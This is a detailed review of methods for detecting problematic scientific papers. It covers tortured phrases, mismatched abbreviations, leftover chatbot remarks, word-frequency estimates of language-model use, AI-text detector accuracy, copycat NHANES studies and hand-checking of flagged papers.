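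Maiti and colleagues also tried to recover the expected phrase. Their program searches a reference collection for the most similar document, then searches that document for the most similar sentence, and finally searches that sentence for the sequence of one to five words closest in meaning to the tortured phrase. In one example, it traced "malignant growth cell lines" back to a sentence about "cancer cell lines". Such a match is better evidence than a low probability because a person can compare the two sentences.

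The program recovered the right term for 71 of 300 phrases (23.67 per cent). SciBERT alone, without a source text, recovered none. But the test supplied the correct source document for every phrase, and in practice the program would first have to find it. One of the reported successes is also doubtful, because the program traced "synthetic cognition" to "intelligence demonstrated", which looks like part of a definition of artificial intelligence rather than the term itself.

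Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Utilisation de modèles de langue pour la détection automatique d’expressions torturées*, compared 320 versions of the hidden-word method. The versions differed in the language model (eight options), the way of averaging (ten), whether they judged words or noun phrases, and whether they used probability or rank. The slides show examples but no scores. The test set had only 130 pairs of sentences, so the best of the 320 versions could easily look several percentage points better than it is and would need a second test on new sentences.

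The same slides describe an experiment in which large language models receive 50 pairs of paragraphs, one containing "convolutional neural network" and the other "convolutional brain organization". A current chatbot would probably recognize far more tortured phrases than SciBERT, since it can process the whole paper and name the expected phrase. But if one noun phrase in a thousand is tortured, and a chatbot found every one while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the sound noun phrases, only about 9 per cent of the phrases it flagged would be tortured.

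### Abbreviations that no longer fit

When paraphrasing software rewords a term but keeps its original abbreviation, the two may no longer match. *Mining tortured acronyms from the scientific literature* (Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Convolutional Brain Organisation (CNN)". A program can look for such mismatches without a list of known phrases, a language model or subject knowledge.

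The program extracts each abbreviation together with the words before it, and accepts the pair if it passes any of these tests:

1. The initials match, as in "Hidden Markov Model (HMM)". "Concealed Markov Display (HMM)" fails.
2. They match if some words don't count, as in "Moroccan Agency of Press (MAP)" or "Hidden Markov Model architecture (HMM)".
3. The letters come from inside a word, as in "Multidrug Resistance (MDR)".
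4. The abbreviation joins shortened words, as in "Residual Network (ResNet)".

If an abbreviation and its expansion fail all the rules, the program labels the pair as tortured. Clausse and colleagues tested the rules on 75 papers with 995 abbreviations, of which 366 were tortured. Recall was 93 per cent and precision was 62 per cent. The work also produced 185 new fingerprints for the screener.

The rules miss a tortured phrase if the abbreviation changes too, as in "Bolster Vector Machine (BVM)" for "Support Vector Machine (SVM)". They would also miss "sign to noise ratio (SNR)", because "sign" and "signal" start with the same letter.

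The 2025 study of the humanities and social sciences used the clue in two ways. To make new fingerprints, Clausse and colleagues took 135 terms with abbreviations from two social science thesauri and ran them through SpinBot. They kept the 121 that SpinBot altered, with mismatches like "World Exchange Association (WTO)". With this method, nobody has to notice a phrase first, but it only works for terms in the thesauri and for spinners that make the same substitutions as SpinBot.

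The 121 fingerprints matched 543 documents, and the 42 older entries matched another 107. The researchers excluded irrelevant and inaccessible documents, read the rest, and found real problems in 26. They found one more in a Hindawi education journal with 760 articles.

They also ran the mismatch program on SSOAR, a repository of more than 87,000 social science documents in which searches using the fingerprints had found nothing. The program labelled 9,322 cases as tortured. By the time of publication, the researchers had checked 5,048 of these by hand and found five problem documents, or about one per thousand cases checked. In the 75 papers, where more than a third of the abbreviations were tortured, 62 per cent of the flagged cases were correct.

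Rarity probably explains only part of the difference. Many of the wrong flags were translated names, such as "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)", where the abbreviation comes from the French. Others had the words in a different order, as in "Hypothesis of Rational Expectations (REH)". Social scientists also vary their terms more freely. The researchers found several papers that used "phone" instead of "telephone" in "computer-assisted telephone interviewing (CATI)", and at first they mistook "internal war" for a tortured form of "civil war", although both are genuine terms.

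### Judging whole paragraphs

A program can also judge whether a paragraph is spun without identifying any phrase. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues created the spun paragraphs that Lay, Martel and their colleagues later used. The training set came from 4,012 Wikipedia articles and contains about 200,000 paragraphs, half of them original and half spun with SpinBot.

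Wahle and colleagues tested the trained programs on other Wikipedia articles, research papers from arXiv, and student theses by people learning English. They reworded some of the test paragraphs with SpinnerChief, a spinner whose output was not in the training data. They set it to replace every fourth word or every second word, but it changed only about 13 and 19 per cent of the words, respectively.

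Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, was the best program overall. The table compares its results on Wikipedia paragraphs with those of human readers and Turnitin, a text-matching service. The readers judged short excerpts, and Wahle and colleagues give one average for both SpinnerChief settings.

| Spinner | Longformer correct | People correct | Text that Turnitin matched |
|---|---|---|---|
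| SpinBot | 99.9% | 78% | 30% |
| SpinnerChief, every second word | 67% | 66% | 50% |
| SpinnerChief, every fourth word | 63% | 66% | 75% |

Turnitin matched 99 per cent of the same kind of text before it was spun. Heavier spinning makes copied text harder to match to its source but easier to recognize as spun, so text-matching software and programs that detect spinning complement each other.

Longformer's near-perfect score applies only to the spinner that produced its training data. On SpinnerChief's versions of arXiv papers, it scored 76 and 78 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Several other models did no better than guessing on SpinnerChief's lighter setting. Detecting a new spinner's output this way would require training on samples of it.

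Even for SpinBot, one flagged paragraph is weak evidence against a paper. Longformer misclassified 0.6 per cent of the arXiv paragraphs. If it errs equally often on original and spun text, a paper with 50 paragraphs, none of them spun, has about a one in four chance of at least one wrong flag. Several flagged paragraphs would be much stronger evidence, and an expert could search them for tortured phrases to add to the list.

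## Screening for text written by language models

A language model chooses words that fit their context, so it doesn't damage technical terms the way a spinner does. A chatbot can rearrange every sentence of a paragraph about random forests and still write "random forest", because the texts it learned from use that term. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) had chatbots rewrite published medical papers to make three new manuscripts, none of which contained a tortured phrase.

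Language models favor certain words, but people use them too, so these words don't reliably identify machine-generated text. Hiding one word at a time and flagging the improbable ones doesn't help either, because a language model mostly writes probable words.

### Chatbot replies left in the paper

Chatbots often add a remark to the user before or after the text they produce, and some authors paste the remark into the paper along with the text. In 2024 an article on lithium batteries in the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* began its introduction with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The journal eventually retracted the article.

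Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, analysed the first 500 papers in Academ-AI, his public collection of such cases. He searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "as an AI language model", added papers from a similar list kept by Retraction Watch, and read each one to exclude those where the context justified the phrase. Many of the 500 contain more than one kind of leftover:

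| Leftover text | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The chatbot refers to itself as "I" or "me" | 55% |
| A mention of its last update or the end of its training data | 49% |
| "Certainly, here is" or "Certainly, here are" | 32% |
| Advice to look for more recent sources | 21% |

The percentages partly reflect what Glynn searched for, so they are a poor guide to what chatbots most often leave behind.

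Thirty-four of the papers are dated before 2022, although ChatGPT came out in November of that year. Glynn excluded such papers only if a reputable index confirmed the date, because unscrupulous publishers can falsify it. Some of the 34 may therefore be recent papers that publishers added to back issues, a practice Proto also describes.

Glynn also found that journals in the collection have higher citation scores than other journals, and he argues that such journals should have the resources to catch these phrases. Size probably explains some of the difference. The median indexed journal in the collection published 363 documents in 2023, compared with 42 for the rest, so it had many more chances to publish at least one careless paper.

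Other counts are smaller. Retraction Watch's *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing* has 92 numbered entries, but one appears twice and two others look like preprints of papers that are also on the list. Science in Poland reports that Artur Strzelecki found chatbot phrases in 89 papers from journals ranked in the top half of Scopus, a large index. For a while, an especially good search term was "Regenerate response", the label of a button under ChatGPT's answers. Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023) reports that Cabanac had used PubPeer to flag more than 30 papers containing the phrase by October 2023. ChatGPT no longer shows that label, so searching for it will turn up few new papers.

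Searches for phrases typical of chatbot output also retrieve papers about chatbots that quote them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The latest crisis* (2024) describes a search for "Certainly, here is" that retrieved ten research articles, eight of them about ChatGPT. A search for "As of my last knowledge update" retrieved six, four of them about ChatGPT. The proportion of relevant results may be higher on Google Scholar, which covers many more obscure sources. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* reports that roughly two thirds of the papers retrieved there involved undisclosed and potentially deceptive use of GPT.

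Once a reader has ruled out quotation, a leftover phrase is close to proof that an author pasted in chatbot output. It doesn't show how much of the paper came from the chatbot, or that anything in it is false. One of Glynn's examples, a paper on COVID-19, states that clinical data on a treatment were limited as of "my last knowledge update in September 2023". The claim may be true, but the date is the chatbot's, and a reader can't tell whether the authors looked for anything newer.

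### Words that became suddenly frequent

Most people who use a chatbot presumably delete the remarks it addresses to them, so researchers estimate how many papers contain its wording by counting words across a whole literature. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched the abstracts on PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for words that were much more common in 2024 than in earlier years. They found 379 that could appear in a paper on any subject, such as "delves", "potential" and "these". Words specific to a subject are less useful because their use can surge for ordinary reasons. For example, "mitogenome" surged in 2016, mostly because of a single journal, *Mitochondrial DNA*.

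Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used the same 379 words on 1.2 million open-access papers. For a single word, the method has three steps:

1. Calculate the share of abstracts that contained the word in each month from 2018 to 2022.
2. Fit a straight line to these shares and extend it, to get the share expected if nobody had used a language model.
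3. Subtract the expected share from the observed one.

In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33 per cent. If human writing stayed on trend, at least 17 per cent of abstracts must have been written or edited with a language model.

The true share is higher, because some of the abstracts that a language model edited would have contained "these" anyway, and others don't contain it at all. Let q be the observed share and p the expected one. Let r be the share of language-model abstracts that contain the word, and β the share of all abstracts that had help from a language model. Then

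q = (1 − β)p + βr

and so β = (q − p) / (r − p). Nobody can observe r, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (q − p) / (1 − p). For "these", that is 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent.

This minimum would equal the true share if every abstract written with help from a language model contained the word. No single word is that common, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers with at least one word from a large set. Adding words to the set brings r closer to 1 but also raises p, and if nearly every human-written paper already contains one of the words, the share of papers containing one can barely rise. They used the set that gave the highest estimate with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

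| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A paper counts here even if its author had only one paragraph edited, and a full paper has more paragraphs than an abstract. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections.

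Most earlier estimates are lower. Kobak and colleagues put the share at 14 per cent of PubMed abstracts in 2024, but this is a minimum because they used only the difference between observed and expected word frequencies. Kyle Siler's 2026 study, which Holzwarth and colleagues cite, found 57 per cent for full papers in 2025. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, measured word frequencies in human papers and in text that a language model had modified, then calculated which mixture of the two best fitted the literature. For September 2024 they estimated 23 per cent of computer science abstracts and 9 per cent of those in the *Nature* family of journals. Estimates of this type depend on the samples of machine text, and two studies got 35 and 18 per cent for computer science abstracts from early 2024.

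In a simulation, Holzwarth and colleagues' method estimated the true share to within 2 percentage points. But the simulation kept human vocabulary constant, so it could not test the method's main assumption, that human vocabulary would have continued its trend from 2018 to 2022.

The estimate for the UK is very sensitive to that assumption. In 2025, 95 per cent of UK papers contained at least one word from the set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, and they estimated language-model use at 28 per cent. This implies an expected share of about 93 per cent. An expected share of 92 per cent would raise the estimate to about 38 per cent, and one of 94 per cent would lower it to about 17 per cent. The estimate for China, 82 per cent, would change by only about one point if the expected share were off by one point.

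This evidence cannot establish that any single paper had help from a language model. Suppose that 680 of every 1,000 abstracts in December 2025 had such help, as the table suggests. "These" appears in 500 of the 1,000, including about 106 (33 per cent) of the 320 written without help and therefore about 394 of the 680 written with it. An abstract that contains "these" thus has a 79 per cent chance of having had help, compared with 57 per cent for one without the word.

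A rarer word might be stronger evidence that a language model was used, but it could also cast suspicion on people who did not use one. Many words in the comparison set, such as "invaluable" and "exacerbating", are marks of a good English vocabulary. In 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, 92 per cent of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one word from the set, against 79 per cent of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96 and 95 per cent.

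Almost all of the 379 words were still more common in 2025 abstracts than in 2022, but the 200 rarest together implied a minimum of only 11 per cent in December 2025, less than half of what "these" implies alone. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* gives "complex and multifaceted" as a phrase more typical of AI than of people, and an author who reads that can delete it. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that some authors avoid the known marker words, while other people pick them up from chatbots and use them in speech, but they don't know which effect is stronger. Either effect makes a list drawn up from 2024 abstracts less reliable each year.

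The estimates also suggest that leftover phrases reveal only a small share of cases. The open-access collection contains very roughly 100,000 papers a year, so 77 per cent of one year's papers would be about 77,000, whereas Glynn's 500 come from all fields and several years.

### A detector trial from 2021

A statistical detector scores one text at a time. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Cabanac and colleagues tried one on *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal with the most tortured phrases. They used the GPT-2 Output Detector, which OpenAI had released to recognize text from its language model GPT-2. They scored the abstracts of 389 articles that the journal had accepted within 30 days of submission, on a scale from 0 to 1.

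| Abstracts | Number | Scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly accepted articles, early 2021 | 389 | 81% |
| Older articles from the same journal | 50 | 16% |
| Articles from journals of SIAM, a mathematical society | 50 | 0% |
| The same SIAM abstracts, translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Chinese abstracts, translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| Elsevier articles from 2021 | 139,236 | 3% |

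The difference between 81 and 3 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, and it justified investigating the journal. But a high score was weak evidence about any single paper. Ten of the 50 SIAM abstracts scored above 0.9 only because Google Translate had processed them, so an honest author who wrote in Chinese and used the same service could easily have got a high score. Even the 3 per cent for Elsevier amounts to more than 4,000 abstracts.

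Mathematics abstracts also scored high. Among the Elsevier journals with at least 25 abstracts scoring 0.7 or more, *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the highest share of such abstracts (72 per cent), followed by the *Journal of Computational and Applied Mathematics* (14 per cent). The *Journal of Differential Equations* had 11 per cent, but so did *Neuroscience Letters*. A likely reason for the high scores in mathematics is the formulaic style that also makes Mathgen hard to detect.

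Scores for single passages were erratic. One paper's garbled copy of a description of a water leak detector scored 0.88, while the original description scored 0.04. But a meaningless figure description in another paper scored only 0.37. Cabanac and colleagues warned that a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an article has flaws. Their trial is now of historical interest because the detector was built to detect text from a 2019 model.

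### How current detectors perform

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model reads the text and gives each of its N words a probability, based on the words before it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wordᵢ))

If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Language models tend to produce text with low perplexity, but so do people who write in plain words.

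Detectors have made serious mistakes with authors writing in a second language. In a 2023 test of seven detectors, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. They made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, but made more when the researchers simplified the vocabulary of those essays. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one of the seven flagged nearly 98 per cent of the non-native essays. The same review reports false-positive rates of up to 8 per cent for medical manuscripts in some types of journal.

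The leading commercial detectors now do much better. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on 200 human texts, including abstracts of research papers, Wikipedia pages and news articles. Neither flagged any of the human texts, and both detected every AI-generated text in the test. With a sample of only 200, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. The human texts came from a public benchmark, which developers may have used to improve their products.

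Another good test is to run a detector on text from before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with university application essays. Pangram and GPTZero label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", and GPTZero adds a low, medium or high confidence. Both programs labeled very few of the old essays "AI". But also counting "Mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence made GPTZero's false-positive rate about ten times higher. Application essays are not scientific papers, but anyone who quotes a detector's error rate has to say which labels it covers. For example, *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* counts an original abstract as a false positive whenever a tool fails to label it human.

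Text that a person wrote and a chatbot edited is the hardest to classify, and it may also be the most common kind in science. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025) tested how polishing by ChatGPT affects detectors' classifications, using dermatology research letters by American authors and by authors from China, Korea or Japan. According to the summary in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025), detectors classified 97 to 100 per cent of the original letters as human-written. After ChatGPT polished them, the detectors flagged 75 to 85 per cent as AI-generated, though only 15 to 25 per cent with high confidence.

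Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) point out in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* that the polished letters got these results whatever the author's language background. This and the low error rate on the originals are encouraging after the results of 2023. Still, Du and Koga object that an American address is a poor sign of a native speaker, since many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. Published letters have also been edited, which may have removed some of the differences.

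It is debatable whether flagging a letter polished with ChatGPT is a mistake, because much of the wording did come from ChatGPT. Readers would be mistaken, though, to conclude from the flag that a chatbot produced the research.

Short passages are even harder to classify. Detectors also do poorly on texts where human and machine sentences alternate, and on machine sentences that a person has edited. Rewriting in general lowers the chance of detection, so a "Human" label is weak evidence that nobody used a chatbot.

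Human judgement can't replace detection software. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, human raters recognized only 5 of 30 human-written texts, taking 13 for AI writing and 12 for a mixture. Doğan and Doğan (2026), in *From the Turing Test to AI detectors*, find it paradoxical to expect a machine to outperform expert readers when language models learn to write like people. But a program can measure regularities that readers don't notice. Word counts did this with SCIgen, and the results for Pangram and GPTZero suggest that some programs now do it too.

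Searches for SCIgen papers have low precision because such papers are rare, but text written with language models is common enough to avoid this problem. Suppose that 530 of 1,000 abstracts were written with help from a language model, and that a detector flags half of them and 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 265 correctly and about 5 wrongly, a precision of 98 per cent. This figure is for finding machine wording, and nobody has measured the precision for finding fraud, which could be very low.

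The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has used Pangram on a large scale. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) analysed manuscripts and reviews submitted to the AACR's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes the main result from *Nature*, that 23 per cent of the abstracts submitted in 2024, and 5 per cent of the peer reviews, contained text that a language model had probably generated. The word-frequency method gave 31 per cent for biomedical abstracts published in the same year. The two figures for abstracts are reasonably close, given that the word-frequency method also picks up light editing.

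### Copycat papers

Maupin and colleagues made their three rewritten manuscripts for a study of "copycat" papers. They wanted to know how often researchers publish the same analysis twice, and whether AI could disguise the repetition. They posted the study on the preprint site medRxiv on 12 September 2025, and a journal published it that December.

They chose papers based on NHANES, an American health survey whose data anyone can download. A PubMed search for January 2021 to July 2025 returned 15,597 papers. After removing comments and papers on a separate Korean survey, they matched the titles against lists of 217 possible causes and 162 health outcomes, which left 3,465 papers. They then read titles and abstracts to find papers that linked the same cause to the same outcome, with only minor changes such as a different range of years or ages. They found 411, or 12 per cent of the 3,465,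 in 112 journals. Three pairs of cause and outcome had six papers each.

The number rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of NHANES papers only doubled. Having more papers on one dataset will produce more coincidences, but not enough to explain an increase this large.

AI is a plausible mechanism. The rewriting test shows that it could have helped, since the three manuscripts took about two hours each and passed a standard plagiarism check. But Maupin and colleagues did not test whether a language model had written any of the 411 papers, and they say they cannot determine the mechanism from their results. Some authors had submitted at nearly the same time, which could mean that a paper mill sold one idea to several customers or that separate teams followed the same trend. An earlier NHANES study, *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate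 study designs and false discoveries*, explicitly declines to attribute individual papers to paper mills.

The timing is not decisive either. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* examines several public datasets and finds that publications based on NHANES departed from their earlier trend in 2023, while those based on FAERS, a database of drug side effects, did so only in 2024. If the release of ChatGPT were the only cause, the dates should be closer together.

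The method is useful whatever the cause, because it compares the subjects of papers and ignores the wording, so even a perfect paraphrase would not hide a copycat paper. It also finds papers that do harm without copying. Three of the 411 report a simple link between vitamin D and depression. In a more careful analysis of the same survey, the link disappeared after adjusting for diet and access to food. The three papers have 30 citations in total on Google Scholar, while the more careful analysis has 2.

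### Whether AI wording should count against a paper

Publishers generally allow authors to use a chatbot for language help if they disclose it. AACR (2025), for example, asks for a sentence of disclosure when AI has produced new text in a conference abstract, and holds the authors responsible for every statement. Inventing data would be misconduct under any policy, with or without a chatbot. Machine wording can appear both in papers that had only language help and in papers with invented data, so the disagreement is mainly about how to treat authors who didn't disclose a chatbot's help.

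Many scientists use AI writing tools without disclosing it. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) describes a study in which Yi Bu of Peking University and colleagues analysed the full text of 75,000 papers by computer and found 76 that disclosed the use of such tools. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that this was one in 40 of the papers suspected of using AI, which implies only about 3,000 suspected papers, or 4 per cent of the total. If the true share were closer to half, as the word counts for 2024 suggest, only about one user in 500 would have disclosed it. The AACR disclosure rate is much higher, probably because its journals ask every author at submission, but it is still below 25 per cent.

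Bu and colleagues also found no significant difference in AI use between journals with a disclosure policy and those without. They conclude that neither bans nor disclosure rules work, and that journals should engage with the technology. Glynn draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing in Bradford's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure, since nobody can say where it ends, and should promptly retract papers with clearly improper AI use. He doesn't think the findings are a reason to use detection software.

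The Peking study shows that announcing a rule changes little, but not what would happen if journals enforced one. Glynn's proposal seems workable for leftover chatbot phrases, where the evidence is close to certain and the authors evidently didn't check their own text. It would be much harder to defend when the only evidence is a high detector score or a few fashionable words.

Treating AI wording as a fault would also affect some authors far more than others. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers had help from a language model, compared with 37 per cent from other countries. Many researchers say in surveys that they use chatbots to translate or correct their drafts, and Du and Koga want journals to support this openly. However, Holzwarth and colleagues warn that authors who only skim a chatbot's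 text may miss weak arguments and false statements.

Those are faults in the content, and a reader can look for them directly. An invented reference is a much better reason to investigate a paper than its style. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers the first seven weeks of that year. In the month just before, 89 per cent of biomedical papers showed signs of language-model use. Even if every paper with an invented reference was written with a language model's help, those papers would make up only about one in 250 of all papers written with such help.

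## Checking a flagged paper by hand

A listing on the Problematic Paper Screener means only that certain word sequences occur in a paper's indexed text. Somebody then has to read the paper and look for evidence that other people can verify. It makes sense to work in this order, because the quick steps come first and may clear the paper:

| Step | What it can establish | What would clear the paper |
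|---|---|---|
| Read each matched phrase in context | The phrase is in the paper and makes no sense there | The match spans two sentences, is a quotation, or is a normal term in the field |
| Recover the expected phrase | Which established term the phrase replaced | The phrase makes sense as it stands |
| Look for a source text | Somebody copied a passage and reworded it | The paper openly quotes or summarizes the source, or only the subject is similar |
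| Test the references | Some cited works do not exist | The works exist, with ordinary mistakes in the details |
| Inspect figures and equations | An image comes from elsewhere or has nothing to do with the paper | The paper credits the source and the image fits the text |

The assessor then considers innocent explanations for whatever is left, decides, and posts a comment on PubPeer if the evidence justifies one.

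### Matched phrases and the terms behind them

According to Cabanac and colleagues, the screener gives assessors a link to each paper, the fingerprints it matched and any existing PubPeer comments. The assessor should find the phrases in the paper itself, because the index can join the end of one sentence to the start of the next. A match in the reference list may just be the title of someone else's automatically paraphrased paper.

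The Problematic Paper Screener's public list gives the expected phrase for most entries. For a phrase that isn't on the list, an abbreviation is often the best clue. In "academic substantive information (PCK)", an example from Clausse and colleagues, PCK stands for "pedagogical content knowledge".

Sometimes recovering one term makes a whole passage clear. The paper on sports injuries that contains "irregular timberland" also mentions "relative dangers and chances proportions", which a statistician would recognize as "relative risks and odds ratios". If you read "chances" as "odds", the surrounding sentences become an ordinary explanation of how to turn a probability into odds. But the paper presents them as the description of a figure, which is a block diagram from a thesis on circuit design.

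Recovering the original term can take two steps. A paper on simulating football refers to "circulatory strain's neural organization". "Circulatory strain" is presumably "blood pressure", which makes no sense here either, but the paper's title mentions a "BP neural network", where BP stands for backpropagation, a method of training neural networks. Some tool seems to have expanded "BP" to "blood pressure" and then replaced the words with synonyms.

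If nobody can suggest an expected phrase, the assessor shouldn't count the match as a tortured phrase. It may be a term from a neighbouring field, or bad English.

### The logistics paper and the abstracts it reworded

The most complete case in Cabanac and colleagues' study of *Microprocessors and Microsystems* is a February 2021 paper on new technology in the logistics industry. Among its tortured phrases, "huge information" could be an innocent word choice, but "arbitrary timberland", used for "random forest", could not.

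The materials and methods section names two companies that have improved transport, "FedEx and Uninterruptible Power Supply (UPS)". The company's name is United Parcel Service, as anyone who works in logistics would know. An uninterruptible power supply is a battery that keeps a computer running during a power cut.

Searching for a tortured sentence is a poor way to find its source, because the source has different words. It is better to search for things that rewording tends to leave alone, such as numbers, names and abbreviations, and to look at the works the paper cites. Here the sources were two abstracts from the paper's own reference list. One describes a study that sorted tweets in Turkish by subject:

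| Abstract of the cited work | Logistics paper |
|---|---|
| "processing and classification" | "preparation and characterization" |
| "Four different sector" | "four different offices" |
| "Random Forests" | "arbitrary timberland arrangement" |
| "general tweets" | "the overall mumble" |
| Banking, 89.97% | "the financial area", 89.97 |
| Football, 84.02% | "soccer", 84.02 |
| Telecom, 73.86% | "correspondence", 73.86 |
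| Retail, 63.68% | "retail", 63.68 |
| Overall, 74.60% | "the absolute", 74.60 |

Five percentages match to two decimal places and describe the same things in both texts, so the overlap can't be a coincidence. The reworded passage also begins "This work contains", like the abstract, so it reads as though the logistics researchers had studied Turkish tweets themselves.

The other abstract, which compares methods of detecting the mood of tweets, mentions "natural language processing (NLP)" and "convolutional neural networks (CNN)". In the logistics paper, these become "Neuro-Linguistic Programming (NLP)", which is a kind of psychotherapy, and "Cable News Network (CNN)". Like the expansion of UPS, each would be correct in another context. They probably came from a tool that looks up abbreviations in a general list. The tool expanded RNN correctly, as "Recurrent Neural Network".

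Two points count in the author's favor, though neither clears the paper. A survey of earlier work is supposed to summarize other papers, and this one lists both papers in its references. Cabanac and colleagues also accept that the wording could have come from translation into another language and back instead of a rewriting tool. But the text still follows other people's abstracts sentence by sentence, and evidently nobody corrected it. The mistake about UPS is in a different section, so the problems aren't confined to the survey.

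The comparison can't show whether the paper's results on logistics are false or who ran the tool. An author, a language service or a paper mill could have run it.

### References, figures and equations

Naddaf and Quill describe how *Nature*'s reporters checked references by hand:

1. Follow the link or DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give each article). If it leads to the cited work, the reference is sound.
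2. If not, search the web for the title.
3. If that fails, look in the archive of the cited journal.

A reference is invalid only if it fails all three steps. If the archive is inaccessible, the reference is unverified, which is a much weaker finding. The person checking also has to compare titles and authors, because an invented reference can have a working DOI that belongs to another paper.

A record in Google Scholar doesn't prove that a work exists, because Google Scholar also creates records, marked "[CITATION]", for works it has found only in other papers' references. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one non-existent reference to citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. If the dates are genuine, somebody made this error without using a chatbot, and others may have copied it.

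A paper on blockchain finance in *Microprocessors and Microsystems* has references whose links are broken or lead to unrelated work. One reference lists its authors as "W. Melody, W. Tune, W. Song", apparently because a spinner found synonyms for the surname Song. Another has a title about "the instability of the Indian financial exchange" and a "counterfeit neural organization with various information sources and yields". Undoing the synonyms suggests a study of volatility in the Indian stock market using an artificial neural network with multiple inputs and outputs. Such a paper may well exist, so the assessor should search for the restored title before writing that the authors invented the reference.

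Some faults are visible without any search. The football paper cites items 16 and 17, but its reference list ends at 15. An honest author could make this mistake by deleting references late, so it matters only alongside other evidence.

**Figures.** Another paper in the journal is about monitoring medical images and nursing patients after heart valve replacement. One of its figures supposedly shows an "Image Detection Sensor". The figure and the paragraph describing it come from an article on the electronics website EDN about a water-leak detector.

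The detector's probe is a sponge with two bare copper wires wrapped in it. The sponge hardly conducts electricity until it gets wet, when its resistance drops and the circuit responds. The heart-valve paper keeps the sponge, the copper wires, the MAX934 chip and its current of 6 microamperes. But rewording can garble numbers, as it did with the resistance, which falls below "a few hundred kilohms" in the original and to "less than one hundred, reduced to several kilo-ohms" in the copy.

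Bad translation can't excuse this paper, because a translated text about heart valves wouldn't contain a wet sponge. Its literature survey does seem to come from a medical source. It opens with "A pamphlet of sickness or harmed heart valves", where "pamphlet" presumably replaced "leaflet", the name for a flap of a valve. Another figure is identical to one in a 2015 article on imaging artificial heart valves, which the paper doesn't acknowledge.

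Cabanac and colleagues looked for the sources of suspicious images with Google Images, by uploading the picture or typing in keywords. They checked only images that were irrelevant or of poor quality. Some images contain clues to their source. A diagram in a paper on infections after breast surgery still shows the address of the website circuitstoday.com. The sports-injury paper's block diagram has a label in Spanish because it comes from a 2008 doctoral thesis in Valencia. A paper on pancreatitis in infants uses the same diagram, with a description that seems to be about the stages of hantavirus infection (the paper's wording is "hunter and viral contamination").

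The assessor checks whether the paper defines the symbols in its equations and contains the results it refers to. A paper on landscape planning mentions a Theorem 1.2 that it doesn't contain, and leaves most of its variables undefined. Undefined variables are common in hasty writing, so the missing theorem is better evidence that a passage came from another text. However, an author who had cut a section could also leave such a reference behind.

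### The journal's records

The dates on which a journal received and accepted its papers can show that something changed in how it handled them. Cabanac and colleagues collected these dates for 1,078 articles in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*:

| Volumes from | Articles | Median days to acceptance | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 579 | 161 | 19 | 1,024 |
| Early 2021 | 499 | 25 | 15 | 1,206 |

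They also looked for blocks of papers whose submission, revision and acceptance dates all matched, give or take a day. They found 111 blocks of at least 10 papers, including 40 of at least 20. The blocks overlap, so these counts can't be added up. One block has 30 papers submitted around 22 November 2020, revised around 9 December and accepted around 14 December.

Cabanac and colleagues could find no satisfactory explanation for the block of 30 papers within a normal editorial process. A special issue's deadline could explain why many papers arrive on the same day, and a guest editor might decide on them all together, but this block included papers from three special issues as well as four regular papers.

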